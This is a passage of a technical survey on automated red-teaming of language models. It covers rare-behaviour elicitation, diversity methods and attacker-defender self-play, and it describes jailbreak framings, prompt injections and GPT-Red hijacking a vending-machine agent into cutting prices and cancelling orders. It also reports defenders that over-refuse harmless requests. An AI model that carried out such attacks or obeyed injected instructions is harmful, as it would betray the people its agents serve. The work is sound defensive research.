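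The right side can serve as the reward. A program samples a response from $q$, has the judge score it, and computes the probability of that response under each of the two models. The target itself never has to show the behaviour. The score $c(y)$ must be above zero for every response sampled from $q$, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Suppose ten different responses show the behaviour fully, and the target writes each with probability 1 in 100,000. Their total probability is 1 in 10,000, so direct sampling would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing one. If $q$ writes each of the ten 10% of the time, each sample gives $\log 10^{-5} - \log 0.1 = -9.2$, which is exactly $\log P(x)$. If a better prompt doubles the target's probability for all ten, the reward rises by 0.69, even though a dozen responses sampled from the target would almost certainly still not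 show the behaviour.

The bound is exact only when $q$ produces these responses in the same proportions as the target does when it shows the behaviour. If $q$ always produced the same one of the ten, the bound would be −11.5 and the reward would be that response's log-probability, as in Du and colleagues' Atoxia. A poor choice of $q$ can hide a real weakness, because the target might misbehave in words that $q$ never produces.

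A policy can also raise such a reward in uninteresting ways. Some investigators that Li, Chowdhury and colleagues trained on the log-probability of a given response learned mainly to ask the target to repeat that response. Transluce's description specifies realistic prompts.

*predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a related idea to measurement. It describes mixing Qwen 3 4B with a less safe version of itself to estimate how often the original model shows rare harmful behaviours, using 30 times fewer rollouts than direct sampling. One objection is that if the less safe version favours a single insult, the estimate can miss all the others, which is similar to the problem with a poor $q$.

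PRBO requires the probability that the target assigns to another model's text, so it isn't a fully black-box method. Transluce used open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, for which anyone can compute these probabilities. For a closed target, a searcher would have to train against an open model and hope that the resulting prompts transfer to the target.

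## Finding many different texts instead of one

A policy that earns the full reward with one working text gets no more reward for finding a second, so it usually undergoes *mode collapse*, writing one text, or one kind of text, over and over with small changes. This doesn't matter to someone who needs a single good prompt, but it is a serious problem in red teaming, because a developer who sees the same weakness a thousand times can fix only that one.

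### Why maximising reward leads to one text

The policy with the highest average reward generates only the highest-scoring text. If one text scores 0.95 and another scores 0.94, it never generates the second.

Training can favor one text over another even when both score equally well. Suppose a policy chooses among 99 texts, each with its own logit. It initially writes text A 2% of the time and each of the others, including B, 1% of the time. A and B always succeed, and the rest always fail. If training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps, B is still at about 1% when A reaches 50%, but has fallen to about 0.1% by the time A reaches 95%. A's lead grows because the more probable of two successful texts gets the larger increase in its logit. When training uses sampled texts, chance can also decide which text takes the lead.

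In theory, a KL penalty would keep A and B at their original odds of two to one. But when the penalty is weak, even small differences in reward change the odds a lot. At $\beta = 0.02$, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a text's relative probability by $e^5$, or about 148. At $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is only 1.6, but the stronger penalty also limits the search for better texts.

Perez and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2022. They gave the KL penalty a weight of $\alpha$ and the reinforcement-learning loss a weight of $1-\alpha$, then lowered $\alpha$ in steps. The table shows the share of questions that drew an offensive reply, along with the questions' Self-BLEU score, which rises as they have more word sequences in common.

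| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Trained to imitate successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 |

With the strongest penalty, the trained generator was about as effective and as varied as the human adversaries. Lowering $\alpha$ by 0.05 doubled the success rate but removed much of the variety. At $\alpha = 0.3$, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the generator had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

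The reward function, $-\log(1-p)$, may have made the collapse worse. Here $p$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 2.3 when $p$ is 0.9 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.99, so the policy could double its reward by raising the classifier's certainty about an already offensive reply.

### Paying for new texts

The most direct remedy is to add variety to the reward. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained a GPT-2 attacker with this objective:

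$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the attack, $y$ is the target's response and the third term is an entropy bonus. The last two terms are novelty rewards that compare $x$ with all the attacks the policy has written so far in training. $B_{\text{words}}$ falls as $x$ shares more word sequences with those attacks, and $B_{\text{meaning}}$ falls as the embedding of $x$ gets closer to theirs.

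Suppose text A scores 0.9 and text B scores 0.6, and the novelty reward subtracts half of a text's average similarity to earlier texts. If nearly all earlier texts resemble A, then A loses about 0.5, which leaves about 0.4. B's average similarity to them is only 0.2, so it loses 0.1 and keeps 0.5. The policy then gets more reward for writing B, until the history also contains many texts like B.

An entropy bonus doesn't take earlier texts into account. It depends only on the policy's current probabilities, so a policy can receive it for choosing at random among the same few texts. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the bonus alone raised embedding variety slightly and left word overlap unchanged. A higher sampling temperature helped somewhat, but even a temperature of 2.0 gave far less variety than the novelty rewards. Raising the weight of the KL penalty increased variety but reduced success,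 as Perez and colleagues had also found.

Against a plain GPT-2, the full method found about as many effective attacks as ordinary reinforcement learning, but its attacks were more varied. Against two instruction-following models, it found a larger number of effective attacks as well as more varied ones, which suggests that the search for novelty helped the policy explore.

Hong and colleagues also report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B, a chatbot with extensive safety training. The classifier probably mislabeled many of these replies. One that it rated 94% likely to be toxic only explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the other three examples in the table are odd rather than offensive. When another team later ran a similar novelty method against the same chatbot, with Llama Guard as the judge, no prompt scored above 0.2 out of 1.

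*Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025) describes a cruder method, called Defender, which gives no reward for prompts that the search has already found. A second method, Teamplay, trains two generators together and adds the KL divergence between them to the reward, which encourages each to write text that the other is unlikely to write.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

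Novelty rewards need careful weights. If they are too small, the policy still collapses, and if they are too large, it writes novel texts that don't work. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, changed the objective instead. They trained the attacker as a *GFlowNet* (generative flow network), a generator that should write each text with a probability proportional to its reward. This gives a balance condition for every text $z$:

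$$Z\,\pi(z) = R(z)$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all texts. Nobody can compute that sum, so training treats $Z$ as one more number to learn and reduces the squared error

$$\big(\log Z_\theta + \log \pi_\theta(z) - \log R(z)\big)^2$$

This is the soft Q-learning condition with $\log R$ replacing the reward and $\log Z$ replacing the value, so the policy can again learn from old texts.

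Suppose there are only three texts, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, so that $Z = 6$. A policy that starts with equal probabilities has $Z\,\pi(z) = 2$ for each text.

| Text | Reward | Squared error at the start | Balanced probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0.16 | 1/2 |
| b | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| c | 1 | 0.48 | 1/6 |

Training raises the probability of a and lowers that of c until all three errors are zero. The balanced policy has an average reward of 2.33. A policy that always wrote a would average 3, so variety lowers the average reward by 0.67.

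Real searches have an enormous number of mediocre texts, which could together take up most of the probability. Lee and colleagues therefore used a sharper reward:

$$R(x) = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\log p(\text{toxic} \mid x, y)\big]\Big)\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

The first factor is in effect the toxicity score raised to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 360 times as large for a prompt whose responses score 0.9 as for one whose responses score 0.5, although the scores themselves differ by a factor of only 1.8. The second factor favours natural text.

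The method was very sensitive to $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and it worked poorly against targets with safety training, for which few prompts were effective. Lee and colleagues added a second stage. They kept every first-stage prompt that was effective and natural enough, then started again from the untrained generator and trained it to imitate those prompts, all with equal weight. Because imitation ignores the exact size of each reward, the generator isn't pushed toward prompts that scored only slightly higher than the rest.

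The next table shows success rates for attackers that trained only against Gemma 2B, a small Google model.

| Training method | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples in the prompt, no training | 18.3% | 8.1% | 20.3% |
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% |

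REINFORCE had the highest success rate on Gemma 2B, but its prompts were nearly identical and failed completely on nine of the ten other models tested. A varied set of prompts is more likely to include some that exploit weaknesses other models share.

The GFlowNet alone did worse than the untrained generator given a few examples, so the second stage, imitation, produced most of the final success rate. That stage still needed the first to find prompts worth imitating. On Llama 2 7B, the GFlowNet collected 9,021 such prompts, while PPO with novelty rewards collected none. The search took almost 42 hours, and the imitation stage took about two. To attack a new target, the searcher can rescore the stored prompts and repeat only the imitation stage.

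### Different goals, then different styles

Another approach is to supply some of the variety from outside the policy. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write thousands of attack goals, each with its own criterion for success. The model invented some of the goals and derived others from an existing collection of human attacks. The attacker, which is about the size of GPT-3.5, receives a goal and a sample attack. A judge then checks the response from the target, GPT-4 Turbo, against that goal's criterion. The attacker also gets a higher reward when its attack is similar to the sample. The samples rarely work, but they differ from one another, so rewarding similarity to them makes the attacks more varied.

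Even with different goals, the attacks often followed a single template, such as a request for a satirical article. Beutel and colleagues therefore had the attacker write five attacks in a row for each goal. It saw its earlier attempts and whether they had worked, and each new attack earned more the less it resembled the closest earlier one:

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t < T}\ \text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\ \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

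Here $p_T$ is the new attack, $p_t$ is an earlier one and "sim" is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way. $\phi_{\text{style}}$ is an attack's embedding after removing the directions spanned by the embeddings of all the sample attacks in the batch. The remainder should reflect how the attack is written more than what it asks for.

Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, the first for an attack's goal and the second for its style. The attacks (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of −0.28, so they look very different. Without the first number, both are 0.6 and their similarity is 1, because they use the same style for different goals.

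The total reward is the product of four terms, which measure success, closeness to the sample, difference from earlier attempts, and length. Because the terms are multiplied, the attacker can't compensate for a low score on one by raising another. The length term was necessary because the attacker had learned to make its attempts look more varied by adding irrelevant text.

The table gives the results for attacks meant to produce unsafe content. Higher style scores mean more variety.

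| Method | Success rate | Style variety |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 1% | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards, as in Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attack each | 89% | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attacks | 86% | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.48 |

The success rates come from a general moderation classifier, which doesn't check whether an attack achieved its assigned goal. By the goals' own criteria, attacks succeeded only 15% of the time in the single-attack version and 3% in the multi-step versions. This is partly because the reward averaged the goal's criterion with the moderation score instead of multiplying them, so an attack that ignored its goal could still earn half of the success reward.

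For prompt injections, the success reward consisted only of the criterion, and the goals worked as intended. The single-attack version succeeded 32% of the time, with a style variety of 0.56, and the version with the style reward succeeded 35% of the time, with a style variety of 0.62. Results differed a lot between training runs, so these small gaps may be due to chance.

### Penalising what earlier generators found

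A searcher can also train several generators one after another and make each avoid what the others do. This is the last stage for the investigator agents of Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, which learn to write a prompt $x$ that leads to a given response $y$. Generator number $i$ trains on the reward

$$r_i(x) = \log p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \bar p_{i-1}(x \mid y)$$

where $\bar p_{i-1}$ is the average of all earlier generators. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a prompt that they were a million times less likely to write earns 6.9 more. The method is a version of Frank–Wolfe optimisation, a standard technique that builds a solution by adding one component at a time. Unlike a list of past texts, a generator assigns a probability to every text, so the penalty also covers prompts that earlier generators could have written but didn't.

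When the task was to make Llama 3.1 8B produce a particular passage, the first generator mostly asked the model to repeat it. The second put related facts in a table before the passage, and the third wrote text that the passage would naturally continue. The entropy of the generators' prompts rose from 0.40 for the first to 2.58 for the second. The second was less effective than the first, as one would expect when the easiest strategy is no longer rewarded, but the fourth regained most of the lost effectiveness.

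On 50 harmful requests, with 25 attempts at each, the four generators succeeded on 98%, 88%, 80% and 86%. In another test, three generators together made the model state 93% of a set of common misconceptions, compared with 84% for the first alone, but they had 75 attempts instead of 25.

The penalty doesn't work well if the earlier generator has collapsed too far. A generator that always uses the same wording gives a very low probability to the same trick worded differently, so the next generator can avoid the penalty by rephrasing. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues ran into this problem and solved it by basing the penalty on a copy of each generator from early in its training, when it already used its main strategy but still varied the wording.

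### Retraining the target

A developer can instead make old attacks stop working. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that even GFlowNets kept to a few easy themes. In one example, three of their prompts were all requests for help in finding a private person's address. The proposed remedy adds a few steps to the search:

1. The attacker trains against the target, and a program saves every prompt that works.
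2. The target writes refusals to these prompts, under an instruction to refuse, and trains on them.
3. The attacker goes back to its untrained state and starts again on the strengthened target.
4. After five rounds, a new attacker learns to imitate the prompts from all rounds.

The easy weaknesses disappear first, so the search moves on to harder ones. Without a reset, an attacker that had already specialised might keep producing text on its old theme.

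Yun and colleagues compared Active Attacks with a plain GFlowNet by retraining one copy of the target on each method's prompts and then attacking each copy with the other method's prompts. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on GFlowNet prompts, while the GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts. The extra training added 6% to the running time.

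The prompts also helped to protect larger models. Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 prompts from each method with a 1.5-billion-parameter target, then used them to retrain a model with 32 billion parameters. Against attacks from all the methods, the model held out 97.6% of the time with prompts from Active Attacks and 71.0% with those from the GFlowNet. With prompts from an untrained generator, it held out 80.1% of the time. Most of that generator's attacks were weak, but they were still better training material than the effective, repetitive ones from ordinary reinforcement learning. (The test included Active Attacks' own prompts, which gave it some advantage.)

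This approach requires a target that the searcher can retrain, so it can't be used directly on a closed model. Retraining also doesn't always prevent collapse. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava trained one attacker against a fixed target and another against a target that kept learning. After 12 updates, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal had fallen to 50% of its original value with the fixed target and 89% with the learning one. In three other runs with learning targets, it fell to 61–63% after 24 updates. Learning targets seem to delay the loss of diversity, though the direct comparison had only one run of each kind.

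The difference from Active Attacks may come from the training procedure. Tava's target was trained for only about a dozen small steps at a time, and the attacker was never reset. In every run, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall. An attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest neighbour in the previous batch had succeeded. Rewarding only success therefore keeps pushing the policy towards attacks like those that have just worked.

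### What counts as different

All these results depend on how researchers measure variety. Word overlap, embedding distance and the number of distinct strategies can give different answers for the same pair of attacks.

| Difference between two attacks | Word overlap | Embedding distance | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trick in other words | Low | Small | One |
| Same trick for an unrelated request | Often high | Large | One |
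| Same trick with irrelevant text added | Lower | Larger | One |
| New trick for the same request | Varies | Often small | Two |

In the first three rows, a policy could earn a novelty reward without finding a new weakness. Beutel and colleagues saw this when they generated attacks with Hong and colleagues' method. The attacks scored reasonably well on variety but looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

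Yun and colleagues found high embedding distances among prompts that nearly all belonged to a few categories of harm. They proposed a "categorical distance", the share of prompt pairs in which Llama Guard assigns the two prompts to different categories. This measure ignores rewording, but it also ignores tactics, so ten different tricks for one kind of harmful request would score zero, while one trick used for ten kinds of request would score close to the maximum.

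The ranking of methods by variety can also depend on the embedding model. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, replaced the goals, names and addresses in each attack with placeholders so that the embeddings would reflect only the method of attack. AutoPI's attacks had fewer techniques in common than those of two rival methods, but with one of the two embedding models, a rival's attacks were still further apart.

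Different measures of diversity can also give different results for the same training run. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava examined in detail the three runs in which the target also learned. Success rates on the first attempt rose from almost zero to between 58% and 85%, while embedding distance fell by 37% to 39%. At first, most of the successful attacks asked for the harmful content in another format, such as a list or a translation. By the end, 63% presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical case. But in two of the three runs, the successes were spread across strategies about as evenly at the end as in the middle of training, so a count of strategies would have shown little collapse.

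Embedding distance fell partly because the attacks got longer. They roughly doubled in length in two of the runs, and longer attacks tended to have closer embeddings even before training. Among attacks of similar length, the fall was smaller, between 28% and 32%. Early in training, embedding distance had risen in two runs, by as much as 66%, so a measurement taken then would have shown the opposite of the final result.

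These differences between measures affect which remedies seem to work. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that an entropy bonus modestly improved both word overlap and embedding distance but lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. When the researchers read the attacks, they found no meaningful gain in variety. The large benefit that Yin and colleagues found from an entropy bonus is consistent with this, because they measured success rate, and their bonus kept the search going while successes were rare.

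*PIPETTE* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about several methods that reward variety. Attackers earned the variety reward by rewording a few strategies, and their estimated coverage of a separate collection of known attacks stopped improving during training. PIPETTE instead keeps a dictionary of the strategies found so far and rewards the attacker for using strategies it doesn't cover. Each successful attack adds new material, and the dictionary is rebuilt regularly so that the attacker doesn't keep earning the reward for a strategy that is no longer new.

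## Training against models that learn to resist

Developers who search for attacks usually want to train the target to resist them. The simplest procedure is to search against a frozen target, then train it on every text that worked. The retrained target may still be vulnerable to attacks that the search never tried. Active Attacks therefore repeats both steps for several rounds, and other methods train the attacker and the target together.

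### A score that moves

In *self-play*, the attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and still finishing its task. Training updates both models, so each trains against an opponent that keeps changing.

The defender has to finish its task because refusing everything would otherwise be a perfect defence. *PIPETTE* trains its two models one after the other, but its rewards show the idea in its simplest form. Let $a$ be 1 if an agent carries out a planted instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and let $u$ be 1 if the agent completes its user's task. Then

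$$R_{\text{attacker}} = a, \qquad R_{\text{defender}} = u\,(1 - a)$$

An agent that stops work at the first suspicious sentence earns nothing, and neither does the attacker.

A text's average reward stays the same over time against a fixed target, but in self-play it also depends on the defender's current parameters. The defender may learn to resist a trick that worked a hundred steps earlier, and an attacker that has settled on that trick then stops getting reward. Stored scores also go out of date, so methods that learn from old texts, such as soft Q-learning, lose part of their advantage.

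The difficulty can also rise with the attacker's skill. An attacker learns little when nearly all its attempts fail, and a defender learns nothing from attacks it always resists, so both models learn fastest when they are evenly matched.

The attacker and defender may not stay evenly matched or make progress. Suppose there are only two tricks and the defender can guard against one at a time. The attacker uses the first trick until the defender learns to resist it, then switches to the second. The defender learns to resist the second but forgets the first, so the attacker switches back. Each model keeps improving against its current opponent, but neither is any better after a full cycle. The stable solution is for both to mix their two options evenly, but ordinary gradient steps tend to circle this point instead of settling on it.

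### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is the largest published example of self-play for red teaming. Wallace and colleagues started the attacker from GPT-5.5, their best model at the time, and trained it against a collection of defenders. It mostly learned to write prompt injections. One round goes like this:

1. A program picks a task, such as answering a question from a set of files, and one of the defenders.
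2. It picks a place where the attacker may write, such as one search result or the body of an email, and a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
3. The attacker drafts a text, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises. It has a limited number of queries. When it is satisfied or out of time, it submits a final version, and the program discards the trial runs.
4. Programs and language models check whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
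5. The program puts a valid attack in its place and lets the defender carry on with the task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal, and the defender earns one for completing its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both.

The validity checks limit the attacker to what a real one could do. Someone who controls part of a web page doesn't control the search tool that fetched it, so the attacker isn't allowed to change how the tool behaves. In a smaller set of tasks, where the attacker tries to get harmful content from a chatbot, the checks also reject requests that already contain the content and only ask for it in another form. Grading mistakes still produced some false wins. For example, when one rule banned Unicode symbols, an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the reply as a violation.

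GPT-Red learns how to search as well as what to write because it can make trial queries in step 3. Wallace and colleagues tested an attacker with no red-teaming training and found that, for the same number of queries, revising one attack after each result worked better than making independent attempts. The gap grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red can also write and run code, so it can generate and compare many variants without composing each one individually.

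In smaller, controlled runs, the attacker's success rate rose as it found a strategy, dipped when the defender learned to resist, and rose again with the next strategy. The attacker used plain commands to ignore earlier instructions early on, and more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the target's own reasoning, later. To see whether the attacker was forgetting old skills, Wallace and colleagues tested versions from different stages of training against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers did better against nearly all of them, so the two models were not just cycling through the same attacks and defenses. Defenders trained against a learning attacker also did better on held-out tests than defenders trained against frozen attackers, even when the frozen attackers could query the defender and revise their attacks.

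With only one defender, however, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies, even though the defender kept learning. Adding several defenders with different strengths helped, because no single trick worked on all of them. In one test, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders. Wallace and colleagues then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight, and many of them failed. The attacker had evidently learned to look for each model's weaknesses. It could still have used just one trick per defender, though. The evidence for variety within a single task comes from reading the attacks, not from a measurement.

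#### Against human red-teamers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on a copy of a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, where the attack is placed in material that an agent reads. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, and the target was GPT-5.1. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%.

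Training explains only part of that gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote one attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could query the target and revise, though GPT-Red did better still. In a separate test on ten data-theft tasks, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new successes.

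In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red misses. The competition used scenarios fixed in advance, so it couldn't test that skill.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the agent's developer and keeps GPT-Red for internal use, separate from the models it releases.

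#### What the defenders gained

After GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of the attacker had already contributed to previous models, from GPT-5.2 on according to the paper and from GPT-5.3 on according to the announcement. The results for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, written into the chat itself | 0.05% succeeded |
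| GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios, with queries | Under 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| Attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning | The model resisted 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Strong indirect attacks and kinds of task held out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

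The last row shows the hardest test. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held out one dataset from each area and all of agentic coding. Because of errors and ambiguities in the grading, no model could reach 100% on some of these tests, so the true resistance may be somewhat higher than measured.

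GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and passed tests for excessive refusal, so it didn't become safer just by doing less. But most of the safety tests used attacks from GPT-Red, which also produced the attacks used in training. An attacker trained further against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. GPT-Red also had less practice with images, long conversations and requests for harmful content. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as far from solved.

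### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Self-play is also attractive in theory because, if it ever reaches a point where neither side can improve, the defender should have no weaknesses left. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* and based a method called Self-RedTeam on it.

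They consider a game in which the attacker writes a prompt, the defender responds, and a reward model rates the result. An unsafe response gets −1 and a safe one gets between 0 and 1. The defender tries to raise the rating and the attacker tries to lower it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies such that neither player could do better by changing only its own. The proof takes three steps:

1. The defender could refuse every prompt, which would earn it at least 0. At an equilibrium it can't gain by switching to this policy, so its average reward must already be at least 0.
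2. Suppose that some prompt still drew an unsafe response. The attacker could send that prompt every time and push the average down to −1.
3. The attacker would then gain by changing its policy, so this wouldn't be an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, therefore, no prompt draws an unsafe response.

The first step assumes that the reward model never rates a refusal as unsafe. "Safe" also means only that the reward model rates a response at least 0, so a defender could satisfy the theorem while giving harmful answers that the reward model fails to recognise.

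The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt, but chatbots usually sample their responses. If the defender samples, the same argument shows only that its average rating for each prompt is at least 0. In principle, half its responses to a prompt that the attacker never uses could be unsafe, if the other half earned the full rating of 1.

More importantly, the theorem describes an equilibrium that training may never reach. An attacker at equilibrium would have to account for every prompt that could work, but a real one samples only a tiny share of them. The game that Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained on also has reward terms that the proof doesn't cover, such as a penalty for refusing harmless requests.

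In Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a simple request, harmful or harmless, to make it more deceptive, and the defender answers the rewritten request. Each role reasons before it writes, and the other role doesn't see that reasoning. A classifier judges whether the request and the response were harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker gets a further reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, which gives the defender practice at telling the two apart.

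Self-play produced attacks that were 21.8% more varied, measured by the distance between their embeddings, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The fixed-defender attacker's attacks became less varied during training. That attacker also kept the harmful or harmless character of the original request only about half the time, so some of its apparent success came from changing the task.

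The next table shows the results for the defenders, which started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training. Both columns use deceptive prompts from WildJailbreak, a standard collection.

| Training | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 69.5% | 94.4% |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 91.8% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary chat examples | 43.2% | 89.4% |
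| Self-play and ordinary chat examples | 24.0% | 80.6% |

Liu, Jiang and colleagues report a 65.5% improvement over training on fixed attacks. That figure compares the last row with the second, so it includes the effect of the chat examples. Self-play reduced successful attacks by 23% when neither method used the chat examples and by 44% when both did. The defender also refused more harmless requests, which probably accounts for some of the gain. As an extreme example, when self-play omitted the private reasoning, only 6.2% of the harmful prompts succeeded, but the model answered just 47.0% of the harmless ones.

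Self-play also did better than fixed attacks on this benchmark in later tests on three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and the standard Llama 3.1 8B. But self-play alone could badly damage ordinary conversation. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it lowered the win rate on a chat benchmark from 35.0% to 14.9%, and adding the chat examples brought the rate back to 35.8%.

### Keeping one side from winning too soon

*Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study, used GRPO to train two separate models, an attacker and a defender, in a method called AdvGRPO. Researchers on an earlier project, AdvGame, had tried GRPO for this kind of training, reported that it was unstable, and chose a different algorithm. All of Microsoft's runs were stable, but some design choices seemed to affect how good the defender became.

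Deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one, so if the attacker and defender both start untrained, the defender soon wins almost every time and neither has much to learn from. AdvGRPO avoids this by first training the attacker alone against GPT-4.1. The two models then take turns training, each getting ten updates while the other stays frozen.

Training is also difficult because each model has several objectives. The attacker gets one reward for the harm in the response and another for a coherent prompt that sticks to its goal. The defender gets rewards for safe answers to harmful requests and for helpful answers to harmless ones. If a program adds up a group's rewards before normalising them, the reward that varies most can outweigh the others.

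Suppose four attacks earn the following rewards for success and prompt quality. The last two columns compare two ways of combining the rewards. The first adds them and then normalises the total. The second, called GDPO, normalises each reward, adds the results and normalises the total again.

| Success | Quality | Advantage if added first | Advantage with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.90 | 0 |
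| 0 | 0.5 | −1.09 | −1.41 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.09 | 1.41 |

Quality hardly matters in the third column, while in the fourth, a difference of 0.1 in quality counts as much as the difference between success and failure. This preserves the weaker signal, but like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it also magnifies small differences that may be noise in the judge's scores. Designers can weight the rewards differently to restore the right priorities.

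In a related approach, Self-RedTeam normalises the attacker's and the defender's advantages separately, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues found particularly important. Early in training the attacker usually wins, so a shared average would make nearly all of the attacker's texts look good and nearly all of the defender's look bad, whatever their individual quality.

The Microsoft team tested AdvGRPO's design by removing one part at a time. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the finished defender, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs. DAN is a collection of prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without rules.

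| Version | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| Rewards added before normalising | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |
| Switching after every update | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
| Attacker starts untrained | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |

The full method did best on average, but with three runs per variant, most of these differences could be chance. The results on WildJailbreak also varied much more between runs without separate normalisation or without the attacker's head start. Separate normalisation probably helped the defender only indirectly, by producing a better attacker, because the defender's responses within a group all earn the same kind of reward. Each group answers a single request, which is either harmful or harmless, so there are no different rewards to normalise separately.

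Training against a stronger attacker also seemed to produce a stronger defender. When the attacker had 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded fell from 31.7% to 21.2%. But the defender answered fewer harmless prompts that look harmful, 88.8% instead of 95.6%.

The larger attacker made almost no difference on DAN (24.0% against 25.7%). The Microsoft team suspect that the attacks were too narrow. The attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests even when the defender kept learning, so the defender may not have learned to resist others. AdvGame's defender did better on both collections, at 8.5% on WildJailbreak and 10.3% on DAN.

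### Larger collections and weaker defences

If narrow attacks produce narrow defences, a large collection of successful attacks may be less useful than its size suggests. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on the paper that introduced *PIPETTE*, in which agents trained on the larger of two collections were easier to hijack in three of four comparisons.

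The researchers ran two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 simulated tasks. They collected each attacker's successful injections and trained each model on each collection, either with reinforcement learning or by imitating the actions it would have taken without the attack. They then tested the trained agents on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack that hadn't appeared in training. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker, which gets extra reward for new strategies.

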